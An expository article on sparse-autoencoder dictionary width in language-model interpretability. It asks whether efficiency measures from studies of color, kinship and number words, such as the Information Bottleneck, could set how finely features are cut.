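# Can the Efficiency of Human Naming Systems Set the Level of Detail for Sparse-Autoencoder Features?

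## Feature dictionaries, word systems and the question of how fine to cut

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of another network, usually a large language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction in the set is called a feature, and ideally a person can say what it stands for, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. An SAE's features form its dictionary, and the number of features is the dictionary's width. Researchers have to choose the width before training. A wide dictionary contains things that a narrow one lacks, but it also cuts the same material into smaller pieces.

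Linguists and cognitive scientists have long worked on a similar problem. A language has a limited stock of words for colors, relatives or numbers, so each word has to cover a range of cases. Several research groups have argued that real vocabularies come close to the best possible compromise between precision and economy. If they are right, their mathematics might also help with SAEs, where researchers still choose the level of detail by rules of thumb.

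Published collections of SAEs mostly leave the level of detail to the user. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models in widths of roughly 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and one million features. On the download page for one set, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, Google generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000 features and suggests browsing an online catalogue to get a feel for what each width contains. For *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen Team at Alibaba made most dictionaries sixteen times as wide as the activity they describe. For two models, the team added dictionaries four times as wide as those to capture finer-grained features. McDougall and colleagues note that the field has no agreed measure of a good SAE, which makes it hard to say how fine the features need to be.

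### From activations to features

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word). In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, this list has 768 entries, so one can picture it as an arrow in a space of 768 dimensions.

Reading an activation one neuron at a time often works badly, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more things to represent than neurons gives each thing a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons. On this hypothesis, the directions overlap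 but this does little harm, because only a few of the things are present at any one token.

An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. It has two halves, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, define as follows:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The first equation is the encoder. It takes an activation x and gives every feature a strength, and the function σ sets most of those strengths to zero. The second is the decoder. Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results (the two b terms are constant offsets). The sum x̂ should land close to the original x. Training adjusts both halves to lower a loss with two main parts:

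$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second, S, is a penalty on using many features, and the coefficient λ sets its weight. Bricken and colleagues used the sum of the strengths as their penalty. One drawback, described in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), is that an SAE can lower this penalty by shrinking the strengths while the same features stay active. Newer designs control the number of active features directly. McDougall and colleagues penalize departures from a target number, while the Qwen Team keeps only the 50 or 100 strongest features.

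L0 is the average number of features active on one input. A dictionary of 64,000 features with an L0 of 50 uses fewer than one feature in a thousand on a typical token.

Researchers set width and L0 directly, but granularity, the range of inputs that one feature covers, results from the two together. Suppose an activation lies at the point (3, 4) and a dictionary has one direction along each axis. The SAE needs both features, at strengths 3 and 4. If we add a third feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8), the SAE can rebuild the same point from that feature alone, at strength 5. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the number of active features falls from two to one and the sum of strengths from 7 to 5. So when a dictionary has room for more features, the sparsity penalty favors features that fit particular combinations.

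This may partly explain why Bricken and colleagues found, in one of their larger dictionaries, more than a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. They allow that the penalty could be too strong. They also think the language model itself may treat "the" in a physics text as a separate case, because this lets it predict the next word more sharply than adding up what usually follows "the" and what usually occurs in physics.

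### One base64 feature, or three

Base64 is a way of writing arbitrary data, such as an image attached to an email, in 64 printable characters. Bricken and colleagues trained a series of dictionaries on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They kept λ fixed and raised the dictionary width in steps from 512 to 131,072.

"Towards Monosemanticity" reports one base64 feature at a dictionary width of 512, which seemed to fire on every token of base64 text. At 4,096 it reports three. One fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third looked arbitrary at first, but it responds strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces in a row. The strings that activate this feature most contain readable text once decoded, and the top strings for the other two do not. At 16,384 there were well over three base64 features.

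The language model was the same throughout. The narrower features are not noise, at least in this case. The digit feature makes another digit much less likely as the next token, and Bricken and colleagues trace this to how the model's input is split into tokens. Neighboring digits normally merge into one token, so a second digit token should not follow a lone digit. The single feature in the small dictionary obscures this regularity. But someone who only wants to flag base64 text would be better off with the small dictionary, because the natural candidate in the larger one is the letters feature, which does not activate on lone digits.

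Dictionary width can matter a good deal for a practical task. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, trained SAEs at five widths from 4,000 to 64,000 on four language models. They then tried to make each model forget facts about invented authors by damping the features most specific to each author. Their score divides the damage to facts the model should lose by the damage to facts it should keep. From the narrowest dictionary to the widest, the score rose from 1.08 to 5.52 in GPT-2 Large but fell from 2.34 to 2.03 in GPT-2 Small. They held the penalty settings fixed rather than L0, so some of the difference may be due to sparsity rather than width.

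### Dividing a domain into words

English speakers who have four things in mind can say "four" or "a few". Xu, Liu and Regier (2020), in *Numeral Systems Across Languages Support Efficient Communication*, use this pair to show the benefit of a finer division. A listener who hears "four" knows the number exactly, while one who hears "a few" has a spread of guesses centered near 4 or 5. Exact words give the listener more information, but a language that relies on separate exact words needs many more of them to cover the same range of numbers, and speakers have to learn and remember them all.

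A language could use one word for everything in a domain, which would be as simple as possible but communicate nothing, or a separate word for each thing, which would be perfectly precise but as complex as possible. Actual languages fall between these extremes. Unrelated languages often have words with the same or similar meanings, and many logically possible meanings never appear. The review *Semantic Typology and Efficient Communication* attributes these patterns partly to the need for efficient communication, drawing on research into kinship, color, folk biology, number and spatial relations.

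Feature dictionaries have the same two extremes. A dictionary with a single feature can convey almost no information about an activation. A dictionary with a feature for every activation in the training data would be a lookup table. The lookup table would do well on the usual loss, with no reconstruction error and an L0 of 1, because neither part of the loss penalizes the width of the dictionary.

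Bricken and colleagues found that a dictionary of 4,096 features preserved 79 percent of what the layer contributes to the model's predictions, and one of 131,072 features preserved 94.5 percent. The gain required 32 times as many features, each of which someone has to train, store and interpret. They estimate that a dictionary 100 times as wide as a layer of 10,000 neurons would need about 20 billion parameters. A theory of how vocabularies balance precision against complexity is attractive here because it includes a penalty for finer distinctions, which the training loss leaves out.

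In the naming studies, a speaker picks one word for one thing, whereas an SAE represents an activation with dozens of features at once, each at its own strength. This difference matters for any attempt to apply a measure from those studies to SAEs.

### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Comparing vocabularies or feature dictionaries requires a unit for measuring their precision and complexity. Much of the work on naming uses bits and relies on three standard quantities from information theory.

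Entropy measures uncertainty as roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which of several possibilities is true. With four equally likely animals, the entropy is 2 bits. If one animal turns up half the time, another a quarter and the other two an eighth each, the entropy falls to 1.75 bits, because asking about the most common animal first lowers the average number of questions.

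Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a language has two words for four equally likely animals, and each word covers two of them. The listener has 2 bits of uncertainty about the animal before hearing the word and 1 bit after, so the word carries 2 − 1 = 1 bit of information. A single word for all four animals would carry 0 bits, and a separate word for each would carry 2. The Information Bottleneck, the method behind the best-known results on color naming, uses mutual information to measure both the complexity of a vocabulary and its accuracy.

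Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL divergence) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Xu and colleagues use it to measure the information lost between what the speaker means and what the listener reconstructs. When the speaker has one definite number in mind, the loss is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the listener gives to that number. If the listener hears "a few" and gives 4 a probability of one quarter, the loss is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. After "four", the probability is 1 and the loss is zero. Xu and colleagues then average this loss over all the numbers, giving more weight to those that people need to mention more often. They call these weights need probabilities, and the full set the need distribution.

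### Efficiency, level of detail and the model's own units

Three questions about a dictionary are easy to run together, and an answer to one does not supply an answer to the others.

Xu and colleagues count a number system as near-optimal if it is more informative than most conceivable systems of the same complexity, or simpler than most that are equally informative. McDougall and colleagues make a related comparison for SAEs of a fixed width, varying L0 and plotting the best reconstruction at each level of sparsity. Efficiency in this sense means avoiding waste, and a coarse dictionary can do that as well as a fine one. An efficient dictionary also may not be the one people want. Bricken and colleagues at first hoped to choose the best dictionary by minimizing the total information in the autoencoder and the data together. They gave this up because the total did not generally track how interpretable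 the features seemed, and dictionaries with hundreds of features active at once could have a lower total than much sparser ones.

If efficient systems exist at many levels of detail, some other criterion must determine which one to use. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary widths and keep the one that suits the task. Hatua and colleagues warn that a dictionary that is too small may merge unrelated concepts into one feature, while one that is too large may leave many features barely used. Their results suggest that the balance between these risks also varies across language models.

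Whether the model itself has units of a fixed size depends on the network, not on how anyone uses the description. Even if such units exist, they would not settle the level of detail. Whole numbers are separate units, for example, but English speakers still find "a few" useful. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of "true features", which an SAE of unlimited width would return and smaller SAEs summarize, though they concede that the correct number of features may not be a well-posed idea. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be divided into smaller ones. They doubt that SAEs find such a set.

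*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares counting features to measuring a coastline, whose measured length grows as the ruler gets shorter. Even in its test on small networks, trained on a task with a known limit on the number of meaningful features, the count depended partly on the sparsity penalty. It leveled off as the dictionary grew only when the penalty was strong enough, and kept climbing when the penalty was weak.

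Some researchers now look for the units in a network's own neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread the early evidence for superposition and that neurons are a network's legible building blocks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that individual neurons could steer a model's behavior about as well as trained methods do, with no dictionary to train. If neurons are the right units, the network's designers set their number when they built it, and there is no SAE width to choose. Anthropic's interpretability team has meanwhile moved its main effort from fully decomposing models to research that could help with safety within about 18 months, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

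## How the efficiency of color naming is measured

Color is convenient for testing whether vocabularies balance precision against economy, because researchers have comparable data from many languages. For the World Color Survey, fieldworkers asked native speakers of 110 languages, all from nonindustrialized societies, to name the same 330 color chips. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, added American English and tested how close each of the 111 vocabularies comes to the best possible balance. To do this, they needed a model of how one person communicates a color to another.

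### From a color to a word and back

A speaker looks at a chip and wants a listener to know its color. The speaker's impression is not perfectly sharp, so the model represents it as a probability distribution over colors, with its peak at the chip. Zaslavsky and colleagues call this distribution a meaning. To decide how far it spreads, they use CIELAB, a three-dimensional map of human color perception in which the distance between two nearby colors roughly matches the difference people see. The meaning of chip c gives each color y a probability that falls off with distance:

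$$m_c(y) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert y-c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The width σ determines how widely a meaning spreads probability over similar colors. The model uses σ² = 64, so σ is 8 units of CIELAB distance, about the distance at which people can comfortably tell two colors apart. A meaning centered on a mid-blue chip gives some probability to other blues and almost none to orange.

The speaker then picks a word according to a naming policy q(w|m), the probability of using word w for meaning m. This policy is the only part of the model that differs between languages. Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated it by counting. If 15 of 25 speakers use a word for a chip, that word gets a probability of 0.6 for that chip. This averages over individuals, so each language has one representative speaker.

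The listener hears the word and works backward with Bayes' rule. After "blue", the listener averages the meanings of all the chips that the speaker might call blue, and gives the likeliest ones the most weight:

$$\hat{m}_w(y) = \sum_m q(m \mid w)\, m(y)$$

Zaslavsky and colleagues prove that no other interpretation loses less information on average, so they call a listener who interprets words this way an ideal listener. The proof assumes that the listener hears every word correctly and knows exactly how the speaker uses it.

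Real listeners don't know that much. In *The color communication game*, Brown and Lindsey (2023) had one person name 30 color samples and another guess which sample each name referred to. They tested 63 pairs of Somali speakers and 70 pairs of English speakers. Partners often used different words for the same sample, and the mutual information calculated from their naming was about 1.7 bits below the maximum possible with the listener's number of color terms. But listeners picked the exact sample more often than a simulation based on the naming data predicted. For example, English speakers used 19 different terms for samples in the teal region, and their partners still chose appropriately. So an analysis of naming data may overstate how well two people's vocabularies match while understating how well they understand each other.

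The last component is the need distribution p(m), which weights each meaning by how often people have to convey it. The main analysis uses the same need distribution for all languages.

### Complexity against accuracy

The Information Bottleneck (IB) combines these parts in a single quantity. An efficient naming policy is one that makes it as small as possible:

$$F_\beta[q] = I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;Y)$$

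Here M is the speaker's meaning, W is the word, and Y is the color, which the model draws at random from M.

The first term, I(M;W), measures the complexity of the vocabulary as the number of bits a word carries about what the speaker had in mind. It would be log₂ 330, or about 8.4 bits, if each of the 330 chips had its own word and all were needed equally often. Complexity differs from a word count because a rare word adds very little and a synonym often adds none, as *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) reports from recent work by Bruneau-Bongard, Chemla and Brochhagen. If speakers choose between two synonyms at random, the choice carries no information about the color. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik list this among the measure's unusual properties, since a synonym is still one more word to learn.

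The second term, I(W;Y), is accuracy: the number of bits that the word gives the listener about the color. It is directly related to the average loss, which the model measures by KL divergence, as Xu and colleagues did for number words:

$$\text{average loss} = I(M;Y) - I(W;Y)$$

The quantity I(M;Y) depends only on the colors and on need, so it is the same for every vocabulary. Each additional bit of accuracy therefore reduces the loss by one bit.

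The trade-off parameter β sets how many bits of complexity one bit of accuracy is worth. A word can never carry more information about the color than about the speaker's meaning, so accuracy never exceeds complexity. When β is 1 or less, no gain in accuracy outweighs the complexity it requires, and a single word for all colors is optimal. As β grows without limit, the optimal policy is a separate word for every chip. The optimal policies for the values in between trace out the efficiency curve. Zaslavsky and colleagues computed the curve numerically, starting from a very high β and lowering it in small steps. This method can find solutions that are only locally optimal, so the true limit may lie slightly above their curve.

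### Four colors and two words

A small example shows where the measure gets its power to tell good vocabularies from bad ones. Suppose there are four colors in a row, all equally needed, and each one blurs into its neighbors:

- color 1 has the meaning (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0)
- color 2 has the meaning (0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0)
- color 3 has the meaning (0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2)
- color 4 has the meaning (0, 0, 0.2, 0.8)

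Before hearing anything, the listener considers all four colors equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Suppose that one word covers colors 1 and 2 and another covers colors 3 and 4. After hearing the first word, the listener averages the first two meanings and gets (0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0). The entropy is now 1.36 bits, so the listener has gained 2 − 1.36 = 0.64 bits. The second word produces the mirror image of this distribution, so the gain is the same.

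If instead one word covers colors 1 and 3 and the other covers 2 and 4, the first word leaves the listener with (0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1). That is still 1.85 bits of uncertainty, and the accuracy is only 0.15 bits. Here are the results for these and some other divisions:

| Division | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One word for all four | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2, 3 and 4 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 1 and 4, 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.28 |
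| 1 and 3, 2 and 4 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Four separate words | 2 | 0.95 |

All three two-word systems have a complexity of exactly 1 bit. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik point out that whenever each meaning always gets the same word, complexity depends only on how often speakers use each word. A vocabulary with compact categories is therefore no simpler than one with scattered categories of the same frequencies. Only the accuracy term can distinguish them, because neighboring meanings overlap.

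Without the overlap, the differences disappear. Suppose each meaning is an exact point, so that color 1 is (1, 0, 0, 0), color 2 is (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. The word for colors 1 and 2 now leaves the listener with two equally likely possibilities, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and so does the word for colors 1 and 3. Every division of the four colors into two pairs has an accuracy of 1 bit and a complexity of 1 bit. When meanings are exact points, knowing the meaning is the same as knowing the color, so accuracy equals complexity for any naming system. Every system therefore lies on the efficiency curve and passes the test.

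The test therefore depends on an assumption about which things resemble each other. For color, that assumption comes from decades of research on perception. Anyone who applies the measure to another domain has to supply a similarity space for it, and the result will be only as reliable as that space.

Similarity can also enter a model through the reward or the assumed listener. *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* (Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues, 2020) simulates a speaker who has one exact color in mind, but rewards each pair of agents according to how close the listener's guess is to that color in CIELAB space. One of its measures of communication cost also assumes a listener who favors colors that resemble the rest of the category.

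### Testing the vocabularies of 111 languages

For each language, Zaslavsky and colleagues looked for the β at which its vocabulary comes closest to the optimum, written β_l. They then calculated two scores. The first is the deviation from the optimum:

$$\varepsilon_l = \frac{1}{\beta_l}\left(F_{\beta_l}[q_l] - F^*_{\beta_l}\right)$$

F* is the lowest value any naming policy can reach at that β. Dividing by β_l converts the gap into bits of accuracy. If the language and the optimal system are equally complex, the deviation is how much less accurate the language is.

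A language could come close to the curve and still divide up the colors quite differently from the optimal system nearby. The second score measures this dissimilarity. Imagine that a speaker of the language and a speaker of the optimal system each name the same color without hearing the other. The more their systems agree, the more one word reveals about the other:

$$\text{dissimilarity} = 1 - \frac{I(W_1;W_2)}{\max\{I(W_1;W_1'),\, I(W_2;W_2')\}}$$

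W₁ and W₂ are the two speakers' words. W₁′ and W₂′ are the words of a second speaker of each system, so the denominator measures how much two speakers share when they use the same system. The score is 0 if the two systems are equivalent and 1 if their words are unrelated.

The languages deviated from the optimum by an average of 0.18 bits, and their average dissimilarity to the optimal systems was also 0.18. For comparison, Zaslavsky and colleagues scored the languages by an earlier standard from Regier, Kemp and Kay, which they adapted to the same model of speaker and listener. The adapted standard measures complexity as the logarithm of the number of major color terms. By that standard, the languages were 0.70 bits from the optimum, and their dissimilarity to the optimal systems was 0.47.

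The two standards also treat the data differently. The earlier one ignores minor color terms and compares each language with the best system that has the same number of terms. To check whether this explained the gap, Zaslavsky and colleagues restricted IB to major terms and got scores of 0.14 and 0.20. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) reports scores of 0.18 and 0.21 for a comparison with optimal systems of equal complexity.

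The advantage of IB is narrower than these numbers suggest, though. If we keep only the most common name for each chip and discard the disagreement among speakers, IB has a dissimilarity of 0.31 and the earlier standard 0.32. The two are about equally good at predicting where one color term takes over from another. IB does better on how gradually this happens, because its optimal systems have soft boundaries:

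$$q(w \mid m) \propto q(w)\, \exp\left(-\beta\, D[m \,\Vert\, \hat{m}_w]\right)$$

According to this formula, the best policy is more likely to use a word if the word is common and its interpretation is close to the intended meaning. For a color halfway between two categories, both words fit about equally well, so the policy uses each some of the time. Always picking the same one would add complexity but little accuracy. The optimal systems under the earlier standard assign one word to each color, so they cannot reproduce the disagreement that the survey found near category boundaries.

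A low deviation is also weak evidence on its own. A language with one color word would score a perfect 0, since that vocabulary is optimal at β = 1. To test whether vocabularies about as informative as real ones would do equally well, Zaslavsky and colleagues made 39 altered versions of each language by shifting all its color names along the hue dimension of the chart. This moves the categories without changing their shapes on the chart. Of the real languages, 93 percent were more efficient than all 39 of their altered versions, and the rest were more efficient than most of theirs.

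They also generated 1,800 artificial vocabularies whose categories are randomly placed and stretched blobs in CIELAB space. These had an average deviation of 0.33 bits and a dissimilarity of 0.39. Real languages do better on both measures, but the random blobs come fairly close. A good part of the efficiency therefore seems to come from giving similar colors the same word.

Efficiency seems to be related to convexity, the property that a category containing two colors also contains the colors between them, but the two are not equivalent. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik summarize several recent studies of convexity. Koshevoy and Szymanik, who measured complexity and cost differently, found that convex systems tend to lie closer to the optimum. Imel and Zaslavsky found that neither property entails the other. In their study, efficiency distinguished real color vocabularies from artificial variants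 better than convexity did, and convexity added little to it.

Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues replicated the same model in *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* (2022) to study how people acquire color terms. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) reports that color terms elicited from language models lie near the same curve.

### How categories multiply as beta rises

In the four-color example, the number of categories changes with β. If each color must always get the same word, F is 0 for one word, 1 − 0.64β for the best two-word system and 2 − 0.95β for four words. One word gives the lowest F up to a β of about 1.6, two words from there to about 3.2, and four words above that. If naming can be soft, so that a color gets different words with some probability, a faint second category can appear at a lower β.

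The full model behaves similarly. As Zaslavsky and colleagues raised β from 1, the optimal system gained a category each time β reached a critical value. A new category starts out weak, with speakers using its word only some of the time for colors they mostly call something else. Culina, spoken in Peru and Brazil, seems to be at this stage with green. A map of the most common name for each color has no green region, but a green category shows up in the full naming probabilities. Agarabi, from Papua New Guinea, and Dyimini, from Ivory Coast, each have six major terms, but Dyimini counts as more complex because its speakers agree more on blue.

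The best-fitting β differs very little between these languages. It is 1.024 for Culina, 1.033 for Agarabi, 1.038 for Dyimini and 1.085 for English. The average across languages is 1.03, where the curve is steep and an extra bit of complexity still adds a lot of accuracy.

The order in which categories appear roughly matches the sequence that Berlin and Kay proposed in 1969 for how color vocabularies grow: dark and light first, then red, then green and yellow, then blue. The main exception is yellow, which emerges first in the model, whereas the simplest vocabularies in the survey have words for black, white and red but no dominant yellow. Zaslavsky and colleagues suggest that these languages may be good but not quite optimal solutions, because they all lie close to the curve. Yellow also emerges early when the model treats all colors as equally needed, which suggests that the cause is the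 similarity space, where the yellow chips stand out from the rest.

### How much depends on the similarity space

Since the similarity space matters so much, Zaslavsky and colleagues repeated the analysis with other assumptions. When they represented colors in CIELUV, another perceptual space, the average deviation was 0.14 bits and the dissimilarity was 0.19. The overall result was the same, but a red category appeared much earlier as β rose. Small random errors in the meanings made almost no difference.

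The amount of blur had more effect. They tried one value of σ² below the original 64 and one far above it, which earlier studies had used:

| Blur (σ²) | Deviation (bits) | Dissimilarity | Average best-fitting β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 1.01 |
| 64 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.03 |
| 500 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.77 |

With sharper meanings, the languages lie closer to the curve but resemble the optimal systems less. We would expect this from the four-color example, because any vocabulary can more easily count as efficient as meanings shrink toward exact points. A small deviation is therefore more informative when the meanings are well blurred, and is best read together with the dissimilarity score.

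The best-fitting β also changes from 1.01 to 1.77, even though the naming data stay the same. The value of 1.03 therefore depends on the assumed level of blur as well as on the languages, and it would make little sense to apply it to a domain with a different similarity space.

The similarity space may also already contain the categories it is supposed to explain, because CIELAB is based on human judgments and people's color words are known to influence how similar colors look to them. Zaslavsky and colleagues think this bias is small, since a single space accounts for widely different vocabularies. A space biased strongly toward English categories, for example, would probably not fit the other languages so well.

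### Estimating what people need to talk about

Nobody has directly recorded how often people in 111 language communities need to mention each of 330 colors. They probably don't need all colors equally often, though that is the simplest assumption, so researchers have tried three kinds of evidence to estimate these frequencies.

Researchers can estimate how often people need to name each color from usage, such as how often color words occur in a large collection of texts, or from salience. To measure salience, Gibson and colleagues (2017) counted how often colors appear in the foreground objects of photographs rather than in the background, assuming that people mostly talk about objects. By this measure, people need to name warm colors more often than cool ones.

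The third is the naming data themselves. For each language, Zaslavsky and colleagues calculated the need distribution under which its words would carry the most information about color, then averaged the results across languages. Suppose a language has one word for color 1 and another for colors 2, 3 and 4. Its words are most informative if speakers use both equally often, so color 1 gets half of the need and the other three share the rest. The method therefore assigns high need to colors whose words cover few other colors.

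Inferring need from color naming risks circularity. If we conclude from a narrow category that people often need to mention the color, we should expect to find that the category suits their needs. Zaslavsky and colleagues address this risk with five-fold cross-validation. They set aside 15 languages that had too few responses for some chips and split the other 96 into five groups. They estimated need from four groups, scored the languages in the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been scored. The averages of 0.18 and 0.18 come from this procedure, so no language contributed to the need distribution used to score it.

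This rules out the crudest form of the problem, in which a vocabulary looks efficient because the researchers fitted need to that same vocabulary. It doesn't rule out a shared bias. If all languages name some color narrowly for a reason unrelated to need, the need estimated from four groups will reflect that pattern and also fit the fifth. Zaslavsky and colleagues also mention that the need distribution inferred from a single language makes that language as complex as it can be. This works against circularity, because an efficient vocabulary should keep complexity low.

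A better check is to use estimates of need that owe nothing to the naming data. Here are the IB scores under three need distributions. The last column compares only the most common name for each chip:

| Need distribution | Deviation (bits) | Dissimilarity | Dissimilarity, most common names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred from naming | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| All colors equal | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
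| Salience in photographs | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The languages stay fairly close to the curve in all three cases. With equal need, 98 percent of them are still more efficient than all their shifted versions, so this result can't be due to the inferred need distribution. But the languages resemble the optimal systems much less under the other two distributions. The evidence that languages are efficient is therefore more secure than the evidence that the theory predicts their categories.

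The salience estimate may fit poorly because it gives very little weight to black and white, which Zaslavsky and colleagues consider implausible. Estimates based on word usage do better. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report a comparison in which the frequency of color words in English texts worked as well as need inferred from naming data, and both worked better than image statistics. *Communicative need in colour naming* (2019) likewise concludes that need has more to do with linguistic usage and the capacity of the vocabulary than with the visual environment. The evidence from word frequency is probably the best answer to the charge of circularity, since word counts in English texts contain no information about where other languages draw their color boundaries.

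The inferred need might only reflect perception, if people give narrow categories to colors that stand out. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) tested this on 80 of the chips in *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need*. For each language, they built an artificial vocabulary with the same number of categories as the language has terms, grouping the chips purely by distance in CIELAB. They then inferred need from the artificial vocabularies as they had from the real ones. The real vocabularies implied the greatest need for a light and a dark color, while the artificial ones implied a stronger preference for warm colors. The need inferred from the artificial vocabularies also fitted the real naming data poorly. Zaslavsky and colleagues conclude that color naming reflects some need beyond what the structure of perception would produce.

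Using a single need distribution for all languages is a simplification. Twomey, Roberts and colleagues found that inferred needs vary between languages, partly with geography and the local plants and animals, and that allowing for this improves predictions of how a language maps colors to words. Need is greatest for the colors of salient objects such as ripe fruit. But language-specific need is harder to check. Researchers who infer it from a language's own color words risk circular reasoning. They can no longer guard against this by estimating need from other languages, so they would have to find separate evidence of what the language's speakers talk about.

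## Kinship and number words, where rules matter as well as categories

Color terms are largely independent of one another, so someone who knows which chips are red still has no definition of "blue". Kin terms and numerals are more closely connected. A grandmother is a parent's mother, and forty-seven is four tens and a seven, so people who know the parts and the rules for combining them need not learn each meaning separately. The Information Bottleneck (IB) measures complexity by how much a word reveals about the speaker's meaning, which doesn't capture how rules simplify a naming system. Researchers who study kinship and number have therefore often measured complexity by the length of the definitions instead.

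### Kin terms as rules over a family tree

Languages classify relatives in many ways. Hallam, Kirby and colleagues give siblings as an example in *Efficient communication drives the semantic structure of kinship terminology*. English speakers distinguish them by sex and Indonesian speakers by age, with *kakak* for an older sibling and *adik* for a younger one. Hindi speakers make both distinctions.

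Kemp and Regier (2012), in *Kinship categories across languages reflect general communicative principles*, asked whether general pressures toward simplicity and informativeness could explain why this variation has limits. Their analysis starts from a family tree with the speaker in the middle. Le, Lindeman and Alhama, in *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming*, adapted the tree to 33 people in five generations. The analysis describes how these people are related using a few primitives, which are basic terms it takes as given, such as "parent of", "female" and "older". Rules combine the primitives into definitions, and a kinship system's complexity is the size of the smallest set of rules that generates all its terms.

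The cost of communication is the average information the listener loses, calculated as for number words. If a speaker says "my brother" and the listener thinks an older and a younger brother equally likely, the loss is 1 bit. Kemp and Regier averaged these losses over all relatives, weighted by the frequency of kin terms in texts.

Words for grandparents show how the two measures work together. English groups grandparents by sex. According to Science News' *Family labels framed similarly across cultures*, Abelom, a language of New Guinea, has one word for both of a mother's parents and another for both of a father's. No documented language has a word for just a mother's father and a father's mother, or for just a mother's mother and a father's father.

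If people mention all four grandparents equally often, these three groupings are equally informative, because each word leaves two candidates and so loses 1 bit. But their definitions differ in length. "Grandmother" takes three conditions: she is a parent of someone, that person is a parent of the speaker, and she is female. The Abelom word for a mother's parents also takes three, but the third is that the connecting parent is female. The word that no language has would take six, because it would need the first two conditions plus four more to specify that either the grandparent is male and the connecting parent female, or the grandparent is female and the connecting parent male.

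Kemp and Regier found that the kinship systems of the world's languages come close to the best possible trade-off between simplicity and informativeness. But the comparison depends on which primitives the definitions can use. If the primitives included "of the opposite sex to", the missing word would also need only three conditions, the third being that the grandparent and the connecting parent differ in sex. We would then need another explanation for its absence.

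Word forms provide some independent evidence about which distinctions matter. Hallam and colleagues studied 1,229 kinship systems, assuming that kinship terms with similar meanings tend to have similar forms, as "grandson" and "grandparent" do. For each language, they looked for the weights on six features that would make similarity of meaning best match similarity of spelling. Generation had a median weight of 0.59, and its weight was never zero. Gender came next with 0.10, and relative age and the speaker's own gender usually mattered least. This method could help researchers choose primitives, but only from the features they thought to include. Hallam and colleagues took theirs from the anthropological literature. Their list includes the gender of the relative and the gender of the connecting relative, but not whether the two differ.

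### A kinship analysis without rules

Le and colleagues replaced the rules with mutual information. They also dropped the blurred meanings of the color model, because people rarely confuse one family member with another as they might confuse two shades of blue. Their measure of information loss is

$$L = H(U) - C + \mathbb{E}_w\left[D[\tilde{q}_w \,\Vert\, q_w]\right]$$

H(U) is the entropy of the need distribution, and C is the mutual information between relatives and words. The last term is the average divergence between an ideal listener's guesses and the actual listener's. With an ideal listener, this term is zero, so the loss is H(U) − C for every vocabulary.

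The same difficulty arises with colors that are exact points. Four grandparents who come up equally often have an entropy of 2 bits. The English grouping, the Abelom grouping and the one no language uses all have a complexity of 1 bit and a loss of 1 bit, so all three lie exactly on the efficiency curve. Le and colleagues can calculate this curve exactly, but distance from it no longer helps explain why some vocabularies exist and others do not.

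The distance from the curve instead measures how far the listener is from ideal. Le and colleagues simulated millions of listeners for English, Dutch, Spanish and Vietnamese, with error rates from 0.1 to 2 percent. Systems with ideal listeners lay on the curve, and the others lay farther from it as errors increased, as the formula requires.

A more useful change is that they estimated need separately for each language, by counting phrases such as "my mother" in texts. English, Dutch and Spanish had similar losses. Vietnamese had a higher loss, even though it has separate words for maternal and paternal grandparents and for older and younger siblings. The counts come from particular kinds of text, so this difference may not hold for Vietnamese in general.

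Le and colleagues also trained pairs of neural networks to name and identify relatives. With listeners who made errors 1 percent of the time, the networks ended up closer to the curve than the human vocabularies did. But as Le and colleagues acknowledge, each message was a single token, so the networks could not develop anything like the English prefix "grand-".

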